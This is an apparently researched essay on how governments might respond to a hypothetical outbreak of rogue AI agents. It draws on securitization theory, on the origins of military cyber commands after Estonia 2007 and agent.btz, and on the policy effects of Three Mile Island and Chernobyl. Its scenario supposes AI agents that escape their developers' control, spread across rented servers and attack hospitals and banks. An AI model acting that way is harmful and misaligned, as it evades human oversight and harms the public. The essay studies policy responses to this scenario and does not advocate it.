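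An audience has to accept the claim that an outbreak is a security threat, but that audience need not be the public. *'Securitization' revisited*, a review of the field by Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, distinguishes moral support from a formal mandate, such as a vote in a legislature. Tony Blair never had the British public's support for invading Iraq in 2003, but Parliament gave him the mandate. After an outbreak, the audience might be Congress, if the president needed money, or the cloud companies, if he needed their servers. Popular support for slowing AI development might not have much influence on the government's response.

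If the audience agrees, the government can take measures that people would normally reject. The usual examples are the War on Terror's prison camp at Guantanamo Bay, wider surveillance and secret drone strikes. After an outbreak, a government might seize data centers, order cloud companies to wipe customers' machines without a warrant, build a military model in secret, or forbid private companies to train anything more capable.

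As Floyd explains in *Extraordinary or ordinary measures*, the theory's founders call securitization successful when a threat to survival leads to emergency action that breaks free of the rules, whether or not the action works. A government could convince everyone that an outbreak threatened the nation, take every power it asked for, and still fail to remove the agents.

### Two speeches about one outbreak

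Most securitization happens between states. *Macrosecuritization and Security Constellations* (Buzan and Wæver, 2009) attributes this to how easily states make enemies of each other, whereas someone who speaks for the whole world has more trouble finding an audience. Macrosecuritization is securitization on this larger scale. It groups many smaller threats under one global threat, and the thing to be protected (the "referent object") can be humanity itself.

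Suppose that rogue agents are running on rented servers in thirty countries. They have emptied bank accounts and shut down hospital systems, and nobody has established whose model they run on. The American president has two drafts of a speech. The first goes like this:

> Hostile AI agents are attacking our hospitals and banks. We do not yet know who sent them, but we know that our rivals are building similar systems, and that whoever masters them first will decide whether we stay free. I am asking Congress for the means to master them first.

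The second describes the same events:

> Machines that nobody controls are spreading through every country's networks, and they can shut down hospitals in any country. Any laboratory, including one of ours, could release something worse. I am asking Congress, and every government whose companies build these systems, to halt the training of stronger ones until we know how to control them.

The first speech justifies a larger budget for cyber forces, a military AI model, and testing exemptions for the companies that build it. It also justifies secrecy and tighter export bans, since a rival could learn from anything the United States published. A pause in training would look like disarming during an attack.

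The second speech justifies limits on training, inspections of data centers (including American ones) and a shared system for reporting where the agents turn up. By its reasoning, a secret military model would be part of the problem, because the laboratory that built it could lose control of it too.

A president who proposes building up defensive AI has an easier job than one who proposes restraining AI. Congress can approve the buildup by itself, and quickly if its members are frightened enough. Restraint also requires China to agree, and until it does, opponents will ask why America should stop alone.

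### Why humanity usually loses

Nathan Sears, a political scientist, studied why speeches of the second kind keep failing. *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, a memorial post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces the abstract of his dissertation. Sears argues that because no world authority can speak and act for humanity as a government does for its nation, the great powers decide the matter among themselves. If they come to see the danger as one to humanity, they may agree on extraordinary action. If each sees it as a danger to its own nation, they compete, and "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat".

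Sears examined the attempt to put atomic energy under international control (1942 to 1946), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968 to 1972) and AI since 2014. He proposed that which fear prevails depends on how stable the balance of power is, how much influence the people raising the alarm have at home, and what leaders believe about the threat.

An outbreak would affect these three unequally. It could quickly change leaders' beliefs. It could raise the standing of scientists who had warned of loss of control, but it would also raise the standing of generals who had asked for cyber weapons. It would do little to steady the balance of power between the United States and China, and might upset it further if one country suffered more damage or learned faster how to fight the agents. So on Sears's theory, even a very frightening outbreak could leave the main obstacle to cooperation in place.

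An outbreak might go better than his cases for one reason. Nations hold together partly because they have outsiders to define themselves against, and humanity as a whole normally has none. Rogue agents could be such an outsider in a way that a warming climate can't, because they would act against people and adapt to human defenses. This would work only if governments believed that nobody controlled the agents. A government that suspected its rival of sending them would go back to treating that rival as the enemy.

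Three cases, one of them unfinished, are also a small basis for a theory. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, agree that every attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons and climate change has failed so far, but find the existing explanations ad hoc. They look for the cause in how existential threats relate to time, since warning of extinction means telling people that humanity's time may run out.

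Hobson and Corry (2023) object in *Existential security* that Sears is too optimistic about security, both as something humanity could attain and as a way to get politicians to take extreme risks seriously. The objection applies to the second speech as well as the first. Inspectors with the right to enter any data center on Earth would hold a great deal of power, and voters would find it hard to oppose a president who claimed to be saving the species.

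### Security arguments in AI policy

Officials and experts have spoken about AI in both ways for years. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, coded the language of 25 American texts from government bodies, technical experts and the press. Most of the technical experts referred to humanity, while the government texts mostly referred to the nation. Some of these government texts identified an enemy and called for urgent action, and others described risks that officials should manage with rules and monitoring.

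The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, wrote much more about militarization in a 2019 report than President Biden did in his 2023 executive order on AI (about 11 percent of coded passages, compared with under 2 percent). It wrote much less about regulation (about 3 percent, compared with 20 percent), and it referred to China 696 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think that a text's framing depends largely on the institution that writes it. This is plausible, and it suggests that the choice of lead agency after an outbreak would affect policy from the first week. But most of the texts focused on threats came from Trump's first term, and most of those focused on risks came from Biden's, so the president may matter as much as the agency.

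Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, argues that officials can easily present military AI as an existential threat, because hardly anyone has seen a rival's systems and nobody can contradict what officials say about them. Commercial AI is harder to present this way, because engineers and customers use it every day and form their own opinions. According to Max, officials are more likely to succeed in presenting AI as a threat if its capabilities are advancing toward decisive military uses, if security agencies can classify the work, and if people already fear a rival.

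An outbreak would strengthen at least the first two factors by demonstrating dangerous capabilities and giving security agencies a reason to keep the evidence secret. Even so, a government might treat the rogue agents and foreign models as mortal threats while millions of people kept using office assistants built from similar models. Max's argument is conceptual, and nobody has yet tested it on a real emergency.

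#### Security as a reason to deregulate

Politicians and companies have often used national security as an argument against regulating AI. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country becomes safer by giving up safety rules to win the AI race. OpenAI, for example, warned the US government in March 2025 of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". That May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which supporters defended as necessary to beat China, but it didn't become law.

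Abiri rejects the three assumptions behind the belief. The first is that a lead in AI lasts. Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, so a country that drops its safety rules gains a few months' advantage. The second is that regulation slows innovation, whereas Abiri holds that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment. The third is that moving faster makes a country more secure, but Abiri expects it to bring more cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, easier access to biological weapons later, and eventually AI that nobody can control.

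The second rebuttal is the weakest, because much of the research behind it is about environmental rules, and a car maker that must cut exhaust fumes is in a different position from a lab that must postpone a training run. The first is better, but a government in the middle of an outbreak might not be persuaded, because it could want those few months. The third would be much easier to believe after an outbreak than before one, at least if the agents had come from a domestic lab with weak controls.

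A government can also keep its safety rules but lower the standard they set. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, compare today's AI industry with the early nuclear industry. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, helped found modern risk analysis during the US-Soviet arms race. He proposed capping the risk from nuclear power at about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people already accept in daily life. He also thought engineers should estimate risks and leave democratic institutions to decide which to accept.

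No one has set a comparable limit for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and some AI safety organizations have chosen their own limits instead, and have loosened the meaning of established engineering terms such as "safety case". Their example of Starr shows that an arms race doesn't force a country to abandon strict standards. After an outbreak, standards would be most likely to slip in the armed forces, which would want defensive agents before anyone had finished testing them.

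Khlaaf and Myers West also disagree with Sears, who hoped that leaders who feared for humanity would act with more restraint. They think that talk of existential risk, like talk of an arms race, has become an excuse to adopt AI faster and check it less. Both effects are possible, because a lab that says its technology could end the world may be asking for limits or asking to be the one that builds it.

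#### China and Europe

*Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (Zeng, 2021) found that China's central government was already presenting AI as a security matter to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Old anxieties about falling behind in technology and the Communist Party's concern for its own survival made this easier. The study is five years old and predates ChatGPT, but it describes a clear case of a government using security language to speed up AI development.

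The same government later restricted AI because of similar fears. According to *ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025), when ChatGPT appeared, Chinese officials worried that they would lose the technological competition and that chatbots might weaken the party's ideological control. They responded with rules for generative AI that were meant to preserve stability at home. If the Chinese government saw rogue agents as a danger to the regime, it could impose severe controls on its own companies even if it had no concern for humanity as a whole.

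Governments also mean different things by safety. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, measured which words appear near each other in official texts on AI from 2023 to 2025. The word most closely tied to "safety" was "health" in the EU's texts, "robustness" in the American ones and "stability" in the Chinese ones. The EU's texts centered on certifying products, and China's on labeling content. After an outbreak, all three governments might agree that AI safety had become a security problem but respond differently. The American result may be out of date, because the texts include Biden's executive order, which Trump has since revoked.

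### Where the theory falls short

Securitization theory is much better at explaining a response afterward than at predicting one, mainly because its founders never said exactly how to tell whether an audience has accepted a claim. Some researchers have proposed looking for a change in policy, but this uses the same change as evidence that securitization succeeded and as the thing securitization explains. That doesn't help anyone predict what a government will do. Scholars have also mostly studied cases where securitization worked, as Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka note, which makes it look more reliable than it is.

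Cybersecurity, the closest case to an outbreak in their review, doesn't fit the theory neatly. American officials warned about cyber threats throughout the 1990s and linked them to terrorism after September 11, and the United States later founded a military cyber command. Yet truly exceptional measures remained rare. One explanation is that private companies run much of the critical infrastructure, so governments had to manage the danger through ordinary risk analysis. Private companies also own the frontier models and most of the servers on which rogue agents would run, so governments might respond to an outbreak in the same way unless it did terrible damage.

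Some comparisons identify conditions that an observer could check before an outbreak, such as how centralized a state is. Vietnam and Indonesia both tried to treat avian flu as a security threat. Vietnam's centralized state got its message across with little resistance, while Indonesia's local governments repeatedly obstructed the national government. By the same logic, the Chinese government could probably get AI treated as an emergency more easily than the US government, because American states, courts and companies can all push back.

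A security framing doesn't necessarily lead to a buildup. Suppose the president in the first speech above had said that the nation was in danger from models that American companies had built and couldn't control. The aim would still be to protect the nation, but the obvious measures would be licenses and inspections. The disarmament veteran who called superintelligent AI a threat to Britain's sovereignty made this kind of argument. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the effect of securitization depends more on how a speaker describes the threat and what measures follow than on whom the speaker wants to protect.

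They also show how self-interest can lead to a treaty. The United States gave up its biological weapons program to make its adversaries less likely to get such weapons, and states negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention only afterward. In the same way, a government that feared AI-designed pathogens might make its labs limit what their models can do in biology, and people in every other country would be safer too. A government that wanted to keep China from stealing model weights might order labs to guard them better. That would also keep the weights from criminals, though it wouldn't in itself restrain AI.

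### Can fear lead to oversight?

On July 10, 2026, six days before news of the Hugging Face attack, Kritski and Almeida argued in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* that fear could make it politically possible to oversee military AI. They drew on the German philosopher Hans Jonas, who wrote in 1979 that modern technology had come to threaten human survival. Jonas thought people agree more easily on the evils they must avoid than on the goods they want, so fear can guide them where hope can't. Kritski and Almeida pointed to nuclear arms control and the ban on biological weapons, which gained support once people understood how bad the alternative was. They also noted that American and Chinese officials had resumed talks about AI in May.

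Kritski and Almeida make a reasonable case that a frightened government need not turn to weapons. An outbreak would give people in many countries the same concrete thing to fear, which scientists' warnings never quite did. Their account of what happens next is less convincing. They acknowledge that neither the US nor China is prepared to slow down, because each fears that restraint would help the other. Both governments have had much longer to organize around that fear than they would have had to organize around fear of an outbreak.

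A frightened government can also put the wrong people in charge. Research on HIV/AIDS and avian flu found that treating a disease as a security threat brought it money and attention, but could also shift the response toward soldiers and intelligence agencies and away from the people who understood the problem. In an AI outbreak, those people would include the engineers at the lab that trained the model. They would know best how it behaves, but a government that regarded the lab as a suspect, or the model as a military secret, might find it hard to use their help.

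## Did early cyberattacks create military cyber commands?

Long before AI agents could break into networks, governments had to decide who should deal with hostile software, and many gave at least part of the job to their armed forces. People usually credit two incidents with prompting the creation of military cyber commands: a flood of internet traffic that overwhelmed Estonian websites in 2007, and malware that reached classified American military networks in 2008. If incidents of that size were enough to create the commands, a rogue AI outbreak would probably lead to a much larger buildup. But if the armed forces were already planning the commands, a government's plans before an outbreak are a better guide to its response than the outbreak itself.

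### Estonia in 2007

In April 2007 Estonia's government moved a Soviet war memorial out of the center of Tallinn, which angered Russia and many Russian speakers in Estonia. For about three weeks, attackers flooded the websites of ministries, banks and newspapers with traffic. In this kind of attack, called distributed denial of service, the attacker secretly takes over thousands of private computers, usually with a virus, and makes them all request the same web page. This can shut down a server without breaking into it. *Loving the Cyber Bomb?* (Brito and Watkins, 2011) explains that a server that easily handles a few dozen visitors will probably shut down under a hundred thousand requests a second. Many people suspected the Russian government, which denied involvement. An Estonian court fined one student.

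On May 14, 2008, Estonia and six other NATO members founded a cyber defense center in Tallinn, but the plan predated the attacks. According to CCDCOE's *Our mission & vision*, the center's own history, Estonia proposed it in 2004, just after joining NATO, and a NATO commander approved the concept in 2006. The same history describes the attacks as a wake-up call to other nations, so they may have helped Estonia find partners. But the United States joined only as an observer, and Britain's and France's plans were unclear at the time, according to Dark Reading's *NATO Members Form Cyber Defense Center* (2008).

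The center opened with a staff of 30 to do research and training. It isn't a military command, and it sits outside NATO's command structure. Since 2010 it has run a yearly exercise in which teams defend networks against live attacks. It also brought together the lawyers who wrote the Tallinn Manual, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations. By 2026 it had 39 member nations.

Estonian computer specialists with ordinary jobs also formed a cyber unit within the Defence League, the country's voluntary defense organization, to help in a crisis. Like the center, the unit mostly adds resilience. The regular armed forces moved more slowly. *The Diffusion of Cyber Forces* (Blessing, 2020) dates Estonia's first military cyber force to 2009, when an existing communications unit took on network operations. A separate Cyber Command followed in 2018, eleven years after the attacks.

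### A flash drive in 2008

The main official account of the American case is *Defending a New Domain* (Lynn 2010), an article by William Lynn, then the deputy defense secretary. Lynn wrote that a foreign intelligence agency put malicious code on a flash drive, which somebody inserted into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. The code copied itself onto a network run by US Central Command and spread undetected through classified and unclassified systems, from which it could send data to servers under foreign control. Lynn called this the most significant breach of US military computers ever.

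According to Blessing, a team from the National Security Agency (NSA) inspected Central Command's networks on Friday, October 24, 2008, and found the worm, known as agent.btz. It had beacons attached, small programs that would send stolen information back to the worm's source. NSA staff wrote software that redirected the beacons to the agency's own storage, and had installed it on the military's networks by Saturday afternoon. The wider cleanup, Operation Buckshot Yankee, took a lot of time and money, Lynn said in remarks reported in *Lynn: Cyberwarfare Extends Scope of Conflict*. Until the breach, he said, officials had not thought anyone could penetrate their classified networks.

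Lynn's article does not name the country responsible, while Blessing says it was Russia and that the flash drive turned up in the parking lot of a base in Afghanistan. Some security experts doubted that spies were involved. SecurityWeek quoted Chester Wisniewski of the security firm Sophos, who called agent.btz a variant of a common worm, neither sophisticated nor particularly dangerous. Anyone could have blocked it by turning off the Windows feature that automatically runs programs from a flash drive.

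Whoever wrote it, the worm exposed confusion at the top of the Pentagon. On Monday Admiral Mike Mullen, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called an emergency meeting, and the armed services sent colonels, although he wanted generals. Mullen then asked the senior commanders who was in charge. The head of Strategic Command said he was, but deferred to Keith Alexander, the director of the NSA, when Mullen pressed him for a plan.

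Eighteen days after the discovery, on November 11, Defense Secretary Robert Gates put the task force that defended military networks under Alexander, who already oversaw the unit that attacked others' networks. On June 23, 2009, Gates ordered the creation of US Cyber Command, which would combine the two. Alexander became its first commander and stayed on as head of the NSA.

### What the Pentagon was already planning

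The US military already had cyber units more than a decade before the agent.btz attack of October 2008, which preceded the creation of Cyber Command by eight months. The Air Force set up an information warfare squadron in 1995. The Pentagon added a joint task force to defend its networks in 1998, after an exercise and then a real intrusion showed how vulnerable they were. In 2001 it gave the task force offensive work too.

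In November 2006 the Air Force announced plans for its own cyber command. It chose the Eighth Air Force, whose main job was flying nuclear-capable bombers, to lead the change. The plan collapsed because of lapses in the Air Force's nuclear work. The service mishandled nuclear weapons in August 2007 and was later found to have also shipped missile parts to Taiwan by mistake. Many in the Defense Department thought that setting up the cyber command had distracted the service from its nuclear mission. Gates forced out the Air Force's two top leaders in June 2008, and the service suspended the new command that August.

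Meanwhile Mike McConnell, the director of national intelligence, was building support for a wider effort. In May 2007 he briefed President Bush on a plan to use cyber weapons against insurgents in Iraq. Bush approved it within ten minutes, so McConnell used the remaining time to talk about defense. He told Bush that the September 11 attacks would have done far more economic damage if the terrorists had corrupted the records of a major bank. Bush gave him 30 days to find a solution, and signed the resulting initiative in January 2008. It was mainly meant to protect civilian agencies, and Congress soon approved $17.3 billion for a five-year plan. McConnell had prompted this spending by describing a hypothetical attack, months before anyone found agent.btz.

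Gates ordered a review of the military's cyber organization in May 2008. In early October, about three weeks before the NSA found the worm, McConnell, Alexander and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs sent Gates a letter proposing a Cyber Command led by the NSA's director. Gates largely agreed, but thought Congress would balk at another top-level command so soon after the one for Africa. He offered a lower-ranking command under Strategic Command instead, and the Pentagon created it in 2009.

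So agent.btz did not create Cyber Command, but Blessing calls the breach a tipping point. That seems right, since it convinced Gates that the NSA's director should lead and that the change could not wait. The Pentagon news article *Lynn Outlines Cyber Threats, Defensive Measures* (Daniel, 2010) likewise described the breach as a wake-up call to speed up cyber defense. Gates was also in a hurry because he wanted to keep Alexander, one of the few officers who understood the subject, and had heard a false rumor that Alexander was about to retire.

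The Estonian attacks had a similar effect on the Tallinn center, whose concept NATO had already approved. Both incidents helped people who had a proposal ready and a good idea of who should run it. After an AI outbreak, officials would probably turn to plans they already had, such as an early-warning system run by the Pentagon or a law to pace frontier training. The plan backed by an agency would start with an advantage.

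### How defense came to include attack

The 1998 task force was assigned to defend networks. Art Money, the Pentagon official who designed it, had wanted it to carry out attacks as well, but the armed services would not give offensive work to a small office with little authority. The task force got that work in 2001, after moving to a larger command with more power and money. In 2005 the Pentagon separated offensive and defensive work again.

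McConnell and Alexander argued for reuniting network attack and defense because attacking, defending and spying on networks require similar technology and skills, and most of the skilled people were at the NSA. They also expected the NSA to withhold secrets from any command it didn't control. Their argument was partly about bureaucracy, but it had a large effect on policy. A failure to keep intruders out led Gates to put the defenders under the commander who ran the attacks.

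Lynn argued that attackers had the advantage because the internet's designers had put openness ahead of security, so the military could not rely on firewalls alone. It needed what he called active defense, meaning systems that used intelligence to stop malicious code as it arrived and teams that hunted for intruders who got through. In Lynn's account, these defenses operated on or at the edge of the military's own networks. But if defenders can't keep attackers out, the same logic also supports trying to stop attacks before they start.

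Officials had reason to be careful about operating on other people's machines. In 2008 a military team took down a website that the CIA and the Saudi government had secretly set up to watch extremists. Commanders believed fighters were using it to plan attacks on American troops in Iraq. The operation accidentally disrupted more than 300 servers in Saudi Arabia, Germany and the United States, and the CIA and Saudi officials were furious at losing the intelligence. During Buckshot Yankee, officials considered using offensive tools to disable agent.btz on computers outside the military, including in other countries. They decided against it because the worm appeared to be meant for espionage, which they thought did not justify an aggressive response.

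These limits loosened. In 2011 the Pentagon drew up a list of approved cyber weapons, which the president could authorize in advance for war zones but only case by case elsewhere. In 2018 President Trump made it easier for commanders to act without his approval each time. That year Cyber Command cut off the internet access of Russia's Internet Research Agency, a company that had spread disinformation during American elections, according to the Heritage Foundation's *2022 Index of U.S. Military Strength* (2021). The command now uses the term "defending forward" to mean disrupting malicious activity before it can affect the United States. The Heritage Foundation's *Cyber Warfare and U.S. Cyber Command* takes this to mean that American forces must fight inside their adversaries' networks.

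Cyber Command grew along with its authority. It started in 2010 with about 750 people and a budget of roughly $155 million. By 2012 the Joint Chiefs had approved a plan for 133 cyber teams. In 2017 Trump ordered the command's promotion to the top tier of military commands, the rank McConnell had first proposed. An unwritten limit of ten such commands had prevented this until Gates had one closed. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, later collected data from 434 military organizations that conduct cyber operations and another 70 that support them. In 2025 the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, called for a separate military service for cyberspace. Congress had already ordered a study of the idea.

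### From seven cyber forces to 61

Blessing counted cyber forces among all UN members with an active military, of which there were 172 by 2018. He defines a cyber force as an active-duty military organization with the authority and ability to direct strategic network operations, which may be defensive, offensive or for spying. Seven states had one in 2000: the United States, Russia, China, Israel, North Korea, Greece and Thailand. Only three more had one by 2007. The total then rose to 25 in 2010, 48 in 2015 and 61 in 2018.

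Growth in cyber forces clearly sped up after the attacks on Estonia, but that doesn't show that the attacks caused it. Between four and five states a year created a cyber force from 2007 to 2018, whereas a single shock would probably have produced a jump and then a leveling off. There were probably several causes, including imitation of the United States once it had a command. Help Net Security's *Offensive cyber power is spreading fast and changing global security* points to Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010 that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment and that many people believe a government built. It spread further than its makers intended, which worried other governments and led them to invest faster in offensive units. If so, a weapon used by a state encouraged the buildup at least as much as any attack that states had suffered.

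The total also makes the buildup look larger than it was. In 23 of the 61 states, the cyber force in 2018 was a task force or an existing unit with some extra duties. Kerttunen, in *Military Cyber Capabilities in War and Society*, finds that few countries have deployable cyber weapons that can support combat. Another 111 states still had no cyber force, though their leaders had seen the same news from Estonia. *International Cyber Operations* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), put the share of UN members with cyber capabilities at over a quarter and rising.

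### Did officials exaggerate the threat?

Brito and Watkins thought so. They borrowed the term "threat inflation" from political science, where it means elites raise more concern about a danger than a disinterested analysis would justify. Their main comparison was the Bush administration's case for invading Iraq, in which anonymous officials gave the press claims about weapons and then cited the coverage as evidence.

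One book Brito and Watkins criticized was *Cyber War*, a 2010 bestseller by Richard Clarke, a former White House adviser, and Robert Knake. It described a hypothetical cyberattack that crashed trains, released clouds of chlorine gas and killed thousands of Americans within 15 minutes. Brito and Watkins found that most of the book's verifiable evidence concerned floods of traffic like the one in Estonia, which can't cause that kind of physical damage. Clarke and Knake also blamed hackers for a 2007 blackout in Brazil that investigators traced to soot on power line insulators.

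Brito and Watkins also looked at who stood to gain. In early 2008, communities in 18 states competed for the headquarters of a new Air Force cyber command, which people expected to bring at least 10,000 jobs. The city of Bossier, Louisiana, started on an $11 million "cyber fortress" with a moat. The Air Force soon abandoned the command. Brito and Watkins treat the competition as one for US Cyber Command. Correcting this strengthens their argument, because politicians were fighting over the jobs before anyone had found agent.btz.

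Princeton CITP's *Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either* agreed that the topic deserved a debate but called Brito and Watkins's conclusions incorrect. Brito and Watkins did accept that Stuxnet was a verifiable threat, because researchers had taken its code apart and largely confirmed what it did to Iran's centrifuges. They wanted officials to declassify enough evidence for the public to check other claims the same way.

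An AI outbreak could pass that test more easily than most cyber threats, because outside researchers might find copies of the agents and study them. But officials might still exaggerate what the agents could do next. Brito and Watkins were as suspicious of new regulation as of new spending, and criticized proposals to license security professionals and inspect internet traffic. People who think officials are exaggerating an outbreak would probably object to limits on AI training for the same reasons.

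### Rules for using cyber weapons

Governments also tried restraint. Since 2004 the United Nations has convened groups of government experts on security in cyberspace. The first group could not even agree that hostile uses of computers might threaten international peace, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. The attacks on Estonia helped diplomacy. After them and the cyberattacks in Russia's 2008 war with Georgia, the experts agreed to discuss the threat. Three of the first five groups produced reports that every member accepted.

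The best-known report, from 2015, listed eleven voluntary norms. For example, states should not knowingly damage one another's critical infrastructure in peacetime or attack the emergency teams that respond to computer incidents. They should help a state that asks for assistance when its infrastructure is under attack. The norms gave governments a shared standard for criticizing one another, but no one can enforce them. Clingendael's *Conflict in Cyberspace*, which drew on trends tracked in 2019, described a rise in reported Chinese espionage, along with continuing attacks and disinformation campaigns.

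The norms were also meant to address how states use cyber weapons, not to stop the buildup, so a government can accept all eleven and still hire more hackers. In the three years after the 2015 report, 13 more states created cyber forces. Lynn had doubted that traditional arms control could work in cyberspace, because attacks are so hard to trace that nobody could verify compliance. He suggested that any rules might have to be modeled on public health or law enforcement.

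An equivalent agreement on AI might forbid governments from deliberately releasing self-spreading agents. That would be worth having, but it would not slow the training of more capable models, which is where accidental outbreaks would come from.

### An attacker with no state behind it

Russia was a plausible suspect in both early cases. A military command is useful against a rival government, which it can spy on, threaten and retaliate against. Rogue AI agents might have no government behind them. Lynn warned of a similar problem in 2010, when he said that a terrorist group may own nothing that the United States can retaliate against. Rogue agents might have only stolen accounts and rented servers. Deterrence also requires a promise not to strike if the other side holds back, and no government would promise to leave the agents running.

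This weakens one argument for more cyber weapons, but most of the buildup after 2008 did not depend on deterrence. Lynn thought the United States should rely mainly on denying attackers any benefit, through better defenses and teams that hunt intruders. Both would be useful against rogue agents, so a cyber command could ask for more money without naming an enemy. It might still name one in the first days of an outbreak, since tracing an attack can take investigators months.

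The hardest decision would be what to do about rogue agents on machines in other countries. In 2008 officials could leave agent.btz alone on foreign computers because they thought it was only spying. Rogue agents that survived on foreign servers could come back after every cleanup at home, so a government would have to ask the host country for help or send in its own cyber forces. The UN norm on assistance covers such a request, at least when the agents are attacking critical infrastructure. If the host refused or took too long, a command trained to fight inside other people's networks would be ready to go in anyway. It might disrupt hundreds of unrelated servers, as the American military did in 2008.

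## Why did nuclear accidents hold back nuclear power?

The cyberattacks of 2007 and 2008 strengthened the case for more cyber forces, but the nuclear power plant accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 weakened the case for nuclear power. After the accidents, many countries built far fewer reactors, and some stopped for decades. An AI outbreak might slow AI development in the same way. But the nuclear industry was in financial trouble before either accident, and the United States and the Soviet Union kept making nuclear weapons after Three Mile Island.

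### The accidents

On March 28, 1979, a water pump stopped at Three Mile Island's second reactor in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down within seconds, but nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after a shutdown. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (Csereklyei, 2013) explains that the control panel didn't show the valve's position, so the operators turned off pumps they needed. About half the core melted before engineers found the problem.

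The steel vessel around the core held. People within 16 kilometers received, on average, about as much radiation as they would get from natural sources in two weeks, and Csereklyei knew of no study that had found an effect on health. The accident still frightened the public. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-disaster at a nuclear plant, had opened less than two weeks earlier. The same kind of valve had failed at another American plant 18 months before, and engineers there had asked for all similar plants to be warned, but the request got lost.

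The accident at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, was far worse. On April 26, 1986, operators were testing whether the plant's turbines, while spinning down after a shutdown, could power the cooling pumps. To keep the reactor running, they pulled out nearly all the control rods, which slow the nuclear reaction, and bypassed the automatic shutdown. In this Soviet design, the reaction sped up when cooling water turned to steam. Explosions blew the cover off the reactor, and graphite from the core burned for ten days. The authorities evacuated about 115,000 people in the first weeks and resettled another 200,000 later. The World Health Organization expected radiation to kill about 2,200 of the 200,000 people who did the cleanup.

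### What governments and utilities did

American regulators stopped licensing reactors for almost a year after Three Mile Island. They then required better operator training, emergency plans for the surrounding area and changes to control rooms. Plants already under construction took longer and cost more, partly because of these rules and partly because of local resistance. The Watts Bar 2 reactor in Tennessee opened in 2016, 43 years after construction began, according to Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power*.

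After the accident, utilities cancelled nearly 100 reactor orders, and for about 30 years nobody in the United States started building a new reactor, although no federal law banned it. The licensing rules count as restraint if the test is whether a rule can delay or stop a new reactor, but much of their effect came through the utilities' budgets.

Some European governments held referendums on nuclear power. Sweden's 1980 referendum led to a decision to close all its reactors by 2010, but about two-thirds were still running at the end of that year. Csereklyei cites research by the political scientist Daniel Nohrstedt, who found that there would have been no referendum without Three Mile Island, and that politicians called it mainly for short-term advantage. The Swedish government refused to speed up the closures after Chernobyl, which was a much worse accident and much closer to Sweden, so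 the size of an accident doesn't predict the response very well.

Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, and Italy closed all four of its reactors. It then became one of Europe's largest buyers of electricity from its neighbors' nuclear plants, according to *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy* (Zampano, 2026). Italy no longer risked an accident at home, but its demand helped keep reactors running across the border.

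### The industry was already in trouble

American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and only four in 1975. They finished none of the reactors they ordered between 1974 and 1978. Hultman and Koomey (2013) find that 40 percent of US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

The oil crisis of 1973 and 1974 caused much of the slowdown in nuclear power. Demand for large power plants had grown by 6 or 7 percent a year in the 1960s, and that growth ended as customers used less energy. Inflation and interest rates rose, which especially hurt nuclear plants because most of their cost comes before they sell any electricity. Some projects cost ten times their original budgets. Utilities had also chosen many different designs, each of which needed its own license, and state and federal regulators did separate reviews.

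The financial explanation also has a weakness. Csereklyei found no significant effect of inflation or real interest rates on construction, although the data were complete for only a few countries. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) finds that nuclear plants, but not coal plants, cost more to build in American states with stronger environmental politics. The paper calls this suggestive evidence that local opposition made reactors more expensive.

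### How much did the accidents matter?

Csereklyei measured how much reactor capacity each of 31 countries began to build each year from 1965 to 2009, and controlled for the previous year's construction starts and energy use and for lasting differences between countries. Since nobody knows how long the effect of an accident lasts, Csereklyei tried every combination of durations for three accidents (the third was at Lucens, Switzerland, in 1969). That took 30,504 regressions per country, and Csereklyei kept the one with the best fit.

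Csereklyei's study found that Three Mile Island had a strong effect on nuclear construction in the United States but no detectable effect worldwide. Chernobyl did have a worldwide effect. Csereklyei estimates that without it, countries would have started building 82 percent more capacity a year during the affected period. The measured effect shrinks by about a third if the model allows for a general downward trend.

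These numbers are less precise than they look. Choosing the duration that best fits the data tends to overstate an accident's effect. In at least half of the observations a country started no reactors at all, so a few reactor starts can change the percentages a lot. Csereklyei also acknowledges that some results are implausible, such as a lasting effect of the Swiss accident on China.

*The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, a preliminary paper by Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), compares the yearly growth in working reactors before and after Chernobyl in the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear plant. After the accident, the average country added between 0.3 and 0.7 fewer reactors a year. In countries that were democracies in 1985, the drop was between 0.7 and 1.2. In the others, it was about 0.3 or zero, depending on the statistical controls.

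A before-and-after comparison can't separate Chernobyl's effect from the effects of everything else that changed around 1986. Oil prices collapsed at about the same time, after Saudi Arabia tripled its output, and cheap oil makes a reactor less attractive. Reactors also take years to build, so some of the shortfall in the late 1980s came from a lack of orders in the 1970s. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian 2023), an earlier abstract by one of the three, partly answers this by tracing the drop to longer construction delays in democracies, which an accident could cause quickly.

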